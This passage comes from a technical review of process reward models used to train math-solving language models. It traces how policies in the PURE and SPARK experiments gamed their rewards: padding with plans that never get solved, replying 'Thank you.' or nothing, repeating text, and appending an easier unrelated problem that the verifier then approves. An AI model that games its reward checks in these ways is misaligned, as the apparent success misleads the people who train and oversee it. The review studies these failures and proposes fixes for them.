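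Alibaba's Qwen team, which includes Zhang and colleagues, kept developing PRMs in 2025 but did not use them as a training reward in the work described earlier.

Several of these developers also loosened or removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Mistral removed it because the policy drifted far even with the penalty, and running the extra model took too much compute. Shang and colleagues removed it to let the policy explore. DeepSeek kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so drift was measured from there. These changes are easier to justify when a rule checks the answer than when a learned PRM supplies the reward.

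### How much the statements can support

R1-Zero's results show that a large model can improve enormously without step scores, but DeepSeek published no matched run with a PRM, so we can't tell whether step scores would have added anything. Later accounts sometimes miss this, as when *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a "notable and surprising finding" of R1 that no PRM is needed. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures with such methods did not mean they were incapable of producing good reasoning models.

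The other reports don't amount to several independent tests either. Mistral credited DeepSeek with "crucial insights" into training on verifiable rewards, and Shang and colleagues cited DeepSeek when they wrote that outcome-only rewards avoid hacking. One researcher told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential". Developers that skipped PRMs after January 2025 may have followed DeepSeek's example without trying PRMs themselves. Cost may also have been a motive. *Beyond Pipelines*, an October 2025 survey, attributes the appeal of outcome rewards to their low cost and reliability.

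DeepSeek's report still deserves some weight. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, roughly 400 times as many as one of Gao and colleagues' runs, and few outside teams could repeat an experiment of that size. DeepSeek had the resources and experience to give PRMs a serious trial, so its report makes it less likely that the difficulties came only from small models or inexperienced teams.

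The missing design details matter more than the missing curve. If DeepSeek added up the step scores, its PRM may have failed for the same reason as the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a different way of combining the scores might have helped. If its method already prevented padding, the failure would be stronger evidence against PRMs themselves. DeepSeek's account fits either case. Later in 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested how much of the trouble with PRMs came from summing the scores.

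## Early 2025: collapse within about 25 updates when step scores are summed

On 9 February 2025, less than three weeks after DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, Cheng and colleagues released code, model weights and training logs for a method called PURE. The team came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tencent. Their paper followed in April and later appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Unlike DeepSeek, they published their PRM, their training curves and their rule for combining step scores. They also compared two such rules using the same PRM and policy, and concluded that summing the step scores was the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

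### The set-up

The policies were three open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family: the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They were trained on about 8,000 problems of medium to high difficulty from MATH. In each update, the policy generated eight solutions to each of 64 problems, and RLOO adjusted the weights once. The team planned 500 updates for the mathematics models and 1,000 for the general one.

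Cheng and colleagues compared three reward setups. The first used only the PRM's scores, so the policy trained without known answers. The second used only a verifiable reward, worth 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The third used PRM scores on every problem and added the verifiable reward on 800 randomly chosen problems, a tenth of the total.

This third mix gave correct answers far less weight than Gao and colleagues did. A correct answer added as much reward as one perfect step, instead of five, and did so on only one problem in ten. A policy that was always right would have earned an extra 0.1 per solution on average.

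### A good PRM for its time

The PRM started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model as one of the policies. The team replaced its output layer with one that classifies steps, trained that layer alone for three passes through PRM800K, and then trained the whole network for one more pass. According to the model card, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, each score is the probability that the step is correct minus the probability that it is incorrect, so a step to which the PRM assigns an 80% probability of being correct scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Scores run from −1 to 1, and anything above zero counts as correct. A blank line marks the end of a step.

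Unlike in Gao and colleagues' runs, a useless line could reduce the total under the sum rule, but only if the PRM gave that line a negative score.

The PRM tested well by the standards of early 2025. Cheng and colleagues reported an average F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point above the best PRM in the original benchmark, which was also trained on PRM800K. Their PRM ranked third among open PRMs on PRMBench, another test of error detection.

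The team also had the PRM pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem, written by a 7B DeepSeek model. Its picks were correct on 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for majority voting and 58.1% for an earlier PRM. On GSM8K it scored 91.6%, slightly below the earlier PRM's 93.0%. The later collapse is therefore unlikely to have happened because the PRM was carelessly built or undertrained. However, these tests combined the step scores with a formula that approximates the minimum, so they did not measure how well the PRM works when its step scores are summed.

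### The collapse, update by update

The sum-rule runs reported in detail used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The benchmark average covers five sets of competition-level problems: MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The team's online training report, *Logs of PURE*, adds later observations to those in the paper.

| Update | What the team observed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Benchmark average of 39.5 | Cheng and colleagues |
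| 25 | Training collapses | Cheng and colleagues |
| 30 | Every tracked measure changes drastically | *Logs of PURE* |
| 80 | Benchmark average of about 30 | both |
| 80 onward | Benchmark average still falling | *Logs of PURE* |
| 300 | Learned reward has risen, verifiable reward is close to zero | *Logs of PURE* |

By update 25, the PURE policy had trained on 1,600 problems, a fifth of the dataset, and had generated 12,800 solutions. Gao and colleagues used 8,192 solutions in each batch, so the PURE policy collapsed after generating about as many solutions as one and a half of their batches.

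In the paper, the run with PRM scores alone and the run with 800 known answers both collapsed at update 25. The paper reports that runs with PRM scores alone used half the learning rate of the others. If this also applied when step scores were summed, the lower learning rate did not visibly delay the collapse.

The records are less clear about the learned reward during the collapse itself. All measures changed drastically at update 30, but the logs don't show in which directions. If the learned reward and accuracy fell together at first, the early damage may have been partly instability, with the policy learning to exploit the PRM later. The evidence of reward hacking is clear by update 300, the only point where the logs show the learned reward rising with the verifiable reward near zero.

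An average of 30 at update 80 also shows that the policy was still solving many problems. The verifiable reward later fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the policy had almost stopped producing correct answers to its training problems.

### Whether the paper and the logs describe the same runs

The logs and the paper probably describe the same experiments. Both give the same averages for the three main runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 48.3 with the verifiable reward, 49.3 with PRM scores and 53.3 with both. The last two runs used the minimum rule. A blog post of 22 February by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) has the same averages and matching scores on all five benchmarks. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match that closely.

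The logs and the paper differ in two small ways. The reported timing of the collapse differs by five updates, which could easily come from reading the same curve differently. The online project is also named after OpenRLHF, a reinforcement learning library, whereas the paper names a different library, veRL. The team may have moved its code between February and April and kept the earlier results, or it may have repeated the sum-rule runs. Either way, the logs match the paper too closely to count as an independent replication.

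### How a wrong answer earns credit

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a nine-step solution from training. The first three steps, which they call thinking, only prepare for solving. The other six attempt the solution, and the PRM gives four of them negative scores.

The table gives each step's return under the sum rule. The last column shows what the returns would have been if the policy had stopped after the third step. Both return columns leave out the baseline and the drift penalty.

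| Step | Part | PRM score | Return, full solution | Return, stopping after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | **2.54** | 2.71 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | **1.57** | 1.74 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | **0.82** | 0.99 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | |
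| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | |

The PRM was reasonably accurate here, since it gave the incorrect steps negative scores. But the three opening steps have positive returns, because their own scores outweigh the negative scores of the later errors. An update based on these returns makes the opening more probable and all six solution steps less probable, including step 4, which scored 0.90 but comes before the errors. The minimum rule would have made all nine steps less probable.

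The six solution steps add up to −0.17, so the policy would have earned slightly more by never attempting the solution. A correct solution would have earned much more than either, with nine steps at 0.9 each totaling 8.1. The sum rule therefore favors planning over solving only when the calculations might go wrong, because a general remark about method is unlikely to score below zero.

The model card contains a second example, included only to demonstrate the code. Neighbors put 18 pink flamingos on a lawn, take back a third, paint those white and return them, then add 18 more pink ones. The question is how many more pink flamingos than white there are. The correct answer is 24, but the sample solution does not subtract the repainted birds and gives 30. Its four steps score about 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08. The first step, which introduces a step-by-step approach and repeats the first fact,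 scores highest. The second step contains the first mistake and the last gives the wrong answer, but both have positive scores, which count as correct. The scores sum to about 1.0, so the wrong solution gets a positive return.

### Plans without solutions

The policy's output followed the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues call it "only thinking, not solving" and print an example in which the task is to compute

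1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°.

The value is exactly 12. The policy's response has seven titled steps. It proposes to rewrite the terms with trigonometric identities, combine the constants, turn cotangents into tangents, look for relationships between the angles and apply known results about sums. The identities it mentions are true. The seventh step, "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", is to add the results from the earlier steps. But the policy never calculated any results, and the response ends without an answer.

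This plan is harder to spot than the single words and emoji in Gao and colleagues' run. It has a normal number of steps, written in full sentences, and could pass for the start of a competent solution, so a monitor that tracked only length and step count might miss it. Checking each response for a final answer would catch it immediately.

The PRM's training helps explain why such plans score well. PRM800K counts a true remark about cotangents as correct even if it doesn't help solve the problem. For this PRM, the team also merged the dataset's neutral labels with the positive ones, which probably raised the scores of vague steps. And because the PRM scores each step without seeing later ones, its score for the first line of a plan can't reflect whether the calculation ever follows.

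Cheng and colleagues point out that learning a high-scoring pattern isn't always harmful. A PRM could improve reasoning by giving high scores to habits such as checking a result or going back to correct an error. In this case, though, the policy could get the reward for planning without carrying out the plan.

### How far summing is to blame

The team's strongest evidence is the comparison between the two rules. With PRM scores alone, the sum-rule run collapsed at update 25, while the minimum-rule run stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Both runs used the same PRM, starting policy and problems, so the rule made a large difference in this set-up. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* repeats the team's explanation that a few high-reward steps can make up for incorrect ones, and presents the minimum rule as the solution.

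However, the sum rule trained stably when the team raised the number of problems with known answers from 800 to 8,000, a result that is in the logs but not in the paper. According to *Logs of PURE*, the resulting model averaged 51.2 on the five benchmarks, and a run with 8,000 known answers that appears to have used the minimum rule averaged 50.9. This difference is negligible, because AMC 2023 has only 40 problems and a single one changes the five-benchmark average by half a point. Both runs scored above the 48.3 of the run with the verifiable reward alone.

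A rough calculation with invented figures suggests why 800 answers were too few. Suppose a planning step always scores 0.9, while a calculation step scores 0.9 when it is right and −0.5 when it is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Seven planning steps then score 0.49 more on average than seven calculation steps. But all seven calculations are right about 70% of the time, so if every problem has a known answer, the calculation steps also earn an average of 0.70 from the answer checker, which outweighs the 0.49. If only one problem in ten has a known answer, they earn just 0.07 from the checker, and planning gets the higher total reward.

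On this reading, summing step scores creates an incentive to avoid risky steps, and the policy starts avoiding them when the reward for correct answers is too small. Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed even though training used known answers, but their PRM gave no negative scores, and their policy and PRM were both much smaller.

The baseline may also have contributed. Cheng and colleagues calculate it by adding up the returns at every token in the other solutions to the problem, then dividing by the maximum solution length of 8,192 tokens instead of the actual length, to avoid a length bias. But if the other solutions are 600 tokens long and have an average return of 2, the baseline is only about 0.15. All three thinking steps in the nine-step example have returns well above that, so all three would become more probable, whereas only the first would with a baseline of 2. If the sum-rule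 runs used the same baseline, as seems likely, training made almost anything with a positive return more probable, whether or not it was better than the policy's other attempts.

Summed scores did less damage in a later study that used a different baseline. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) also adds up the step scores from each point onward, but subtracts the average over all the solutions to the same problem and divides by the spread. A 1.5B Qwen2.5 model trained with these summed scores as its only reward reached 34.0% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for the verifiable reward alone. Multiplying the step scores into a single reward for the whole solution gave only 14.2%, even though a product of scores between 0 and 1 can't grow with the number of steps. Avoiding a sum therefore isn't enough to make PRM training work. The policy and PRM were different from PURE's, so comparing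 the two papers doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

Averaging the step scores can also fail in training, as Gao and colleagues' hand-padded solutions had suggested. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares training with the average and with the minimum on medical exam questions, keeping all other settings the same. With the average, the learned reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The loss was small compared with the collapse in PURE, but here too the policy could add high-scoring steps and leave its weakest reasoning uncorrected. This supports one part of Cheng and colleagues' explanation, that good steps can make up for bad ones.

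Training can also collapse early under the minimum rule. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used PURE's code and minimum rule with a different PRM, also trained on PRM800K's human labels. With that PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, almost as early as in the sum-rule runs. The learning rate was twice what Cheng and colleagues had used with PRM scores alone, which may have hastened the collapse. Still, the run collapsed early without summing, so the choice of PRM may matter as much as the rule for combining its scores.

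## Later failures when only the lowest step score counts

Summing step scores let a few good steps outweigh a fatal one, so Cheng and colleagues used PURE, which trains the policy to raise the lowest step score in a solution instead of the total. People who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each one the same way, by its weakest step. With PRM scores alone, the PURE run lasted until about update 270, compared with update 25 under the sum rule, but it still failed. Other PURE runs failed in different ways.

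### From the sum to the minimum

The minimum rule gives every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one a return equal to that lowest score, because the policy wrote the low-scoring step as a continuation of the earlier ones. Later steps get a return of zero, since they cannot raise the minimum. A solution with nine steps scored 0.9 each has a return of 0.9, whereas the sum rule would give 8.1.

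Multiplying the step scores would also have penalized weak steps, but Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons against it in a blog post. Two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward, and the product shrinks towards zero in long solutions. For example, nine steps scored at 0.9 have a product of only 0.39.

The team implemented the rule by reweighting the scores and then letting the training program add them up as before. The new score for step i is

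rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

where r₁ to rₙ are the PRM's scores. The factor that multiplies rᵢ is a weight, and the weights in a solution add up to 1. Low scores get large weights. T is a temperature, unrelated to the one used in sampling, and the smaller it is, the more the lowest score dominates. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and every other step gets zero, which gives exactly the returns described above.

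The table applies the formula to the nine-step solution from the previous section, again without the baseline or the drift penalty. The paper illustrates the method with T = 1, but the team trained with T = 0.1.

| Step | PRM score | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 | Return, exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
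| 4 | 0.90 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

At T = 0.1, step 7 has 82% of the weight and step 5 has 15%. The three planning steps had positive returns under the sum rule but now have negative ones, so a failed solution no longer trains the policy to plan more.

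Cheng and colleagues point out that the first incorrect step, step 5, gets the largest penalty. This is true at T = 1, but at the temperature they used for training, the four correct steps before it get practically the same penalty. A verifiable reward penalizes the steps of a wrong solution in much the same way, and the policy has to learn from other, better solutions that the early steps were correct.

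The formula only approximates the minimum, so each line of padding can still raise the return slightly. If the single weak step in a solution scores 0.5, then at T = 0.1 about 90 extra lines scoring 0.95 each would raise the return to 0.72. Under the sum rule, one such line adds 0.95 to the return.

The team also compared three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, in runs of 230 updates that combined PRM scores with some known answers. The average over five benchmarks was 45.6 at T = 0.1 and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1. Most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.01 comes from four competition problems. The paper also reports the same five scores for T = 0.1 as it does elsewhere for PRM scores alone, so one label is probably wrong. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that 0.1 is the best setting.

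### Accuracy under the minimum rule

All three policies improved with the minimum rule. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, in percent. "Both" means PRM scores on every problem and a verifiable reward on about 800 of the 8,000 problems.

| Policy | Start | Verifiable reward | PRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
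| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training on a verifiable reward, and combining the two worked best each time. Training with the PRM was also faster. On MATH-500, runs with the PRM needed around 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of the run with only the verifiable reward.

The team saved the policy every 50 updates, and these figures come from the best saved version. The 49.3 for the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was therefore measured before the policy broke down. Choosing the best version requires problems with known answers, even though the training used none, so someone without known answers would need another way to tell when to stop.

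The headline average of 53.3 depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC 2023, the policy trained with both rewards solved 33 of the 40 problems, while those trained with either reward alone each solved 24. That difference accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between 53.3 and 48.3. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0 with both rewards, 45.4 with the PRM alone and 45.3 with the verifiable reward alone. The other two policies trained with both rewards better support combining them, because their lead over training with the verifiable reward alone stays above three points without AMC.

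### Answers that shrank to one step

One failure came from the baseline. In an early version, the baseline was the average reward per step in the other solutions to the same problem, and the team subtracted it from each step's reward. A solution with six steps therefore had the baseline subtracted six times.

Take two solutions to one problem whose reweighted scores both add up to 0.6. Solution A has two steps and solution B has six. If they are the only two in the group, each supplies the other's baseline:

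| | A (two steps) | B (six steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Baseline per step | 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1 | 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 |
| Total subtracted | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 |
| Advantage at the start | **0.4** | **−1.2** |

The two solutions earned the same reward, so training should not favor either one. Instead, it makes A more probable and B much less probable. A one-step solution with the same reward would do even better against B, with an advantage of 0.5. The bias reverses when rewards are negative, but a policy that is learning to score well on the PRM will mostly have positive ones.

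The policy responded by omitting the blank lines that mark the end of each step. According to *Logs of PURE*, the run converged to a single, excessively long step per answer. In the printed example, the task is to find the median from Q in triangle PQR, where PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32. The response correctly observes that the median splits the triangle into two right triangles, which would give the correct answer, 30, in one line. But it then places the corners at coordinates that contradict the given lengths and arrives at √545, about 23.3. Because all of this is a single step, the PRM gives one score to the correct observation and the error together, which in effect makes it an ORM.

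Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the baseline, described in the previous section, once from each return, however many steps the solution has.

The minimum rule may itself favor short solutions, though less strongly. An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it. If each step has a 10% chance of a bad score, a six-step solution has no bad scores 53% of the time, compared with 90% for a one-step solution. Gadetsky and colleagues later saw a policy's answers shrink to one step when they used PURE's code with a different PRM, so the faulty baseline is probably not the only cause.

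### Empty and irrelevant replies

With the baseline fixed, the runs that used only PRM scores failed in a different way. The policy replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. These replies explain why the reported run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B diverged at around update 270. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone, and they describe these replies as the most common form.

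The proposed explanation is that the PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without access to later ones. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a solution could follow it, so the PRM gives it a high score even though the reply ends there.

The minimum rule helps explain why the policy would prefer such a high-scoring reply to a real solution. Suppose "Thank you." scores 0.9. Under the sum rule, it earns far less than a solution with nine steps that each score 0.9, which earns 8.1. Under the minimum rule, that solution also earns only 0.9, and a single doubtful step would lower its score, so a real solution can match the empty reply but rarely beat it.

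The nine-step example shows the same incentive. With T = 0.1, the full solution has a return of −0.66, while stopping after the three planning steps would have given about 0.79. The minimum rule therefore favors stopping early much more strongly than the sum rule did, where the returns were 2.71 for stopping early and 2.54 for the full solution.

The run lasted ten times as long, probably in part because a policy can only reinforce replies it samples. Under the sum rule, each failed solution directly raised the probability of its own planning steps. The minimum rule instead lowers their probability after a failed solution, and the policy gains from stopping early only once it samples a reply that does so. A model trained on mathematics would rarely answer a problem with "Thank you." at first, but once such replies appear and earn high scores, they can spread quickly.

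### Whether the failure is inevitable

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reward hacking "is inevitable when rely solely on PRM", and that changes to the algorithm can only delay it. DeepSeek had used similar wording in January 2025 but did not publish its experiments. Cheng and colleagues provide a training curve and propose a mechanism, but their evidence covers three related policies and one PRM.

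The mechanism doesn't make the failure inevitable either. An ORM built on the same kind of left-to-right network avoids the problem because it scores a solution after the last word. A PRM could do something similar if its input marked the end of the reply and its training data included replies that ended too soon. A simpler measure is to give no reward to a reply without a final answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. PURE used no format rewards, so its runs don't show how much this would have helped. The policy might have learned to attach a guess to an empty reply, but that is a different failure from the one the paper calls inevitable.

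Later runs are also evidence against the strong reading. Gadetsky and colleagues trained both Qwen2.5-Math policies with PURE's minimum rule and their own PRM, which also read from left to right and used no human labels. With its scores as the only reward, the policies completed all 532 planned updates without signs of reward hacking, even at their higher learning rate, but the same PRM failed on Qwen2.5-7B. *Linking Process to Outcome* also reports stable training without known answers, using step scores tied to the chance of a correct final answer.

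None of these runs was long enough to rule out a later failure, but they show that a model can be trained against a PRM that reads from left to right for about 500 updates without producing empty replies. The claim holds for PURE's own PRM, since every PRM-only run with it eventually failed, but the evidence does not establish it as a general law.

The team suggested two remedies for future work. One was to use generative PRMs, which might recognize a meaningless reply. The other was to keep retraining the PRM on the policy's latest output, which DeepSeek had described as resource-intensive.

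### A collapse in which reward and accuracy fell together

The third failure happened in a run that did use known answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the team doubled the PRM's scores while leaving the reward for a correct answer at 1. Training went well for about 360 updates and then collapsed within a few more.

The team tracked how many solutions reached the length limit and how many were highly repetitive. To measure repetition, it took the text from each point in a solution to the end, compared every pair of these endings, and counted how far the two matched from their first word. Repeated passages produce long matches. Solutions with a repetition score above 0.2 counted as highly repetitive.

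| Update | What the team observed |
|---|---|
| before 360 | wrong solutions are longer and more repetitive than correct ones, with no visible harm |
| 361 | for the first time, some solutions marked correct are highly repetitive or cut off at the length limit |
| 365 | rewards and accuracy on MATH-500 drop sharply |
| up to 380 | length and repetition rise steeply in correct and wrong solutions alike |

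The PRM's reward and accuracy fell together within about five updates, so this was not a divergence.

Cheng and colleagues blame what they call pseudo-positive samples, which are long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepts. The checker can't distinguish a clean solution from one that repeats itself for thousands of words but contains the right number. Training on each accepted solution then makes all of its repeated text more probable. The PRM could in principle have scored the repetition low, but its training data contained no such text.

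The timing supports this account. Repetition had long been present in wrong solutions without causing a collapse, and the collapse began when repetition spread to solutions marked correct. But both changes could be symptoms of a policy that was already becoming unstable, since a policy that repeats itself more often will do so in some correct answers too.

The team tried treating repetitive solutions as wrong, giving them a reward of 0 instead of 1, but this "does not help much". They explain that the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure did not detect, for example by restating a sentence with near-synonyms. The matches between endings then break off after a few words, so the repetition score stays low.

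A second possible reason is how the reward was calculated. If the lowest step score in a repetitive solution was 0.9, the solution received a doubled PRM reward of 1.8, even without the point for a correct answer. On problems without a known answer, there was no such point to lose. A reward of zero is also not a penalty. The PRM reward fell once the collapse was under way, so it can't have favored repetition throughout, but it may have encouraged much of it in the first few updates.

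It is hard to say how much the doubling contributed, because the run with ordinary weights that the team reported as stable for 500 updates also used a different policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A comparison of four ways of estimating the advantage on Qwen2.5-7B makes the choice of algorithm a less likely cause. Results were similar for the first 150 updates with all four, which included RLOO and the second network that PPO uses. Only the variant without a group baseline or a second network showed a sudden spike, at around update 220.

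### What known answers for a tenth of the problems achieved

Adding a verifiable reward on 800 problems prevented the empty replies in the main run. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way was about as stable as training it with the verifiable reward alone, and it produced the 53.3 average. The same 800 answers had not visibly delayed the collapse under the sum rule.

An example with invented scores shows why they could matter more here. Suppose "Thank you." earns 0.90 from the PRM, while a genuine solution earns 0.85 because one of its steps looks slightly doubtful. If genuine solutions are right 70% of the time, the checker adds 0.07 on average, as in the previous section's calculation. This raises the genuine solution's average reward to 0.92, above the 0.90 for "Thank you." Under the minimum rule, unlike the sum rule, the gap between the two PRM scores can stay this small however long the solution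 is.

The same arithmetic shows the method's limits. If the PRM's lowest score for a typical genuine solution is 0.6, a bonus of 0.07 is too small to close the gap to 0.90. Doubling the PRM's scores, as in the run that collapsed at update 365, also doubles the gap that the known answers have to close.

A tenth is not a special proportion of known answers, either. *Logs of PURE* reports average scores of 48.3 with 80 known answers, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with 8,000. A run on 80,000 problems, again with known answers for a tenth of them, averaged 49.4. Much of this variation comes from AMC 2023, where the four scores range from 65.0 to 82.5.

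Results from other teams are mixed. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, PURE averages 46.7 across six benchmarks with verifiable rewards and 42.2 without them, compared with 43.7 for a policy trained on the verifiable reward alone. These averages support combining the two kinds of reward, though PURE scored 70.0 on AMC 2023 both with and without verifiable rewards.

Gadetsky and colleagues had less success when they combined known answers for a tenth of the problems with their human-labelled PRM, using the same learning rate as PURE's mixed runs. One of three runs on Qwen2.5-7B failed before the first saved version at update 50, and for at least one of the others they had to evaluate a version saved before reward hacking began. They also had to use an earlier saved version for the runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The share of known answers that stabilized training with PURE's PRM was therefore not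 enough with another PRM trained on the same human-labelled dataset.

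## Reward models that write out their checks: appended problems, split steps and single steps

Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained their policies against discriminative PRMs, which output a number for each step. In 2025, several teams hoped that generative PRMs, which write out a judgment of each step, would be harder to exploit. After seeing a policy learn to reply "Thank you.", Cheng and colleagues called developing them "both urgent and crucial". In *RL Tango* (2025), a team from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab expected generative PRMs to be harder to hack because they sample their judgments, so the same solution can earn different rewards. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) also favored generative PRMs, but warned that it is often unclear where one step ends and the next begins.

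The argument from randomness is weak because training raises the average reward over thousands of solutions, and noise averages out. If a PRM wrongly approves a bad habit nine times out of ten, the habit still receives 90% of the full reward on average. Written reasoning is a better reason for hope, because a model that has to explain its judgment may notice that a reply never answers the question. *CAPO* (2025) was more cautious, describing methods that rely on an auxiliary model as "inherently vulnerable to being hacked", although it also used a language model to find the wrong steps.

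In *SPARK* (December 2025), whose method is also known as ScalePRM, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues at Amazon and UCLA trained a policy on several rewards built from generative PRMs. The policy cheated in a different way on almost every one.

### The PRMs and the four rewards

The team wanted to train policies without known answers, so it built its PRMs without them too. A 14B Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32B Qwen model checked each solution 16 times. For each step, the team took the majority judgment, then kept one written check that agreed with the majority throughout. It fine-tuned the 14B model on about 63,000 of these checks, in three versions:

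- The ORM writes only a final verdict, Yes or No.
- The PRM marks each step correct or incorrect, then gives the final verdict.
- The PRM-CoT (for "chain of thought") explains its judgment of each step before marking it, then gives the final verdict.

On ProcessBench, the PRM had an average F1 score of 67.5 and the PRM-CoT 65.7, compared with 57.5 for PURE's PRM.

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The team first fine-tuned it on worked solutions with tags marking each step and the final answer, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems. Each update used 256 problems with 16 solutions each, so 66 updates covered the set once.

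In the formulas below, F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, y is 1 if the final verdict is Yes and 0 if it is No, and k of the n steps are marked correct.

| Name | Reward or advantage |
|---|---|
| Process-aware | F × y |
| Step-augmented | F × (0.6 × y + 0.4 × k/n) |
| Selective advantage | the process-aware advantage, set to zero on steps whose mark disagrees with it |
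| Global step-reward | 0.8 × the process-aware advantage + 0.2 × an advantage from step rewards of +1/n or −1/n |

Despite its name, the process-aware reward uses only the PRM's verdict and no step scores. The PRM marks the steps before it writes the verdict, and these marks influence the verdict.

### A second problem after the answer

The format rule requires exactly one answer section, one boxed result and nothing after the answer. When the team dropped this rule and based the reward on the verdict alone, training failed with all three reward models. With the PRM and the PRM-CoT, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates. Accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME competition problems fell to near zero.

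The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In the printed example, Aya walks 9 kilometers each morning and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. The outing takes 4 hours if she walks at s kilometers per hour, and 2 hours and 24 minutes at s + 2 kilometers per hour. The question is how many minutes the outing takes at s + ½ kilometers per hour.

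The policy writes 9/s + t/60 = 4 and 9/(s + 2) + t/60 = 2.4, subtracts one equation from the other and correctly finds s = 2.5, but then gives 2.5 as the final answer. It still had to work out that the walk takes 3.6 hours at that speed, which leaves 24 minutes for coffee, and that at 3 kilometers per hour the outing takes 3 hours and 24 minutes, or 204 minutes. Instead, it multiplies the matrix (−1 10) by −½. The response correctly gets (½ −5), boxes the result, repeats the multiplication and receives a reward of 1.0.

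Rahman and colleagues explain that the PRM judges the appended problem instead of the assigned one. The example also allows another explanation. The printed steps of the walking problem contain no false statement, so a line-by-line check may find little to mark as wrong until it reaches the answer, and the response ends with a correct result. Under either explanation, the PRM did not check whether the result answered the question.

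The generative PRMs saw the whole response before writing their checks, and they still approved responses that left the problem unsolved. This weakens Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the empty replies in PURE, which is that the PRM scores each step without seeing what follows. Randomness in the generative PRMs' verdicts didn't help either, since a reward of 1.0 means that practically every verdict was Yes.

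The ORM run lasted longer, progressing smoothly until about update 400 and then collapsing suddenly. The argument for written checks implies the opposite result, though a single comparison can't show that writing out the steps caused the earlier failure. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a policy against another verifier that judged only final answers, a fine-tuned 1.5B model that had performed well in static tests. After about 450 updates, the training reward diverged from the reward that GPT-4o would have given, and training eventually collapsed.

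Policies trained without a PRM can also learn to append problems. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a policy for confident text, measured by how sharply a language model's predictions favored particular next tokens. When a fixed copy of the starting model measured confidence, the policy began to append an already solved problem at around update 100, responses grew abruptly longer, and accuracy collapsed. Letting the policy measure its own confidence, so that the scorer changed with it, prevented this in their run. But when Rahman and colleagues tried the confidence method, accuracy collapsed after about 150 updates because the policy had learned to give wrong answers confidently.

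Restoring the format rule stopped the appended problems in the *SPARK* runs. The rule needs no known answers and takes little compute, because a second boxed result is easy to detect. But it doesn't fix the PRM's weakness. A policy could in principle still solve an easier problem inside the permitted format, although *SPARK* reports no such case.

### Splitting one step into many

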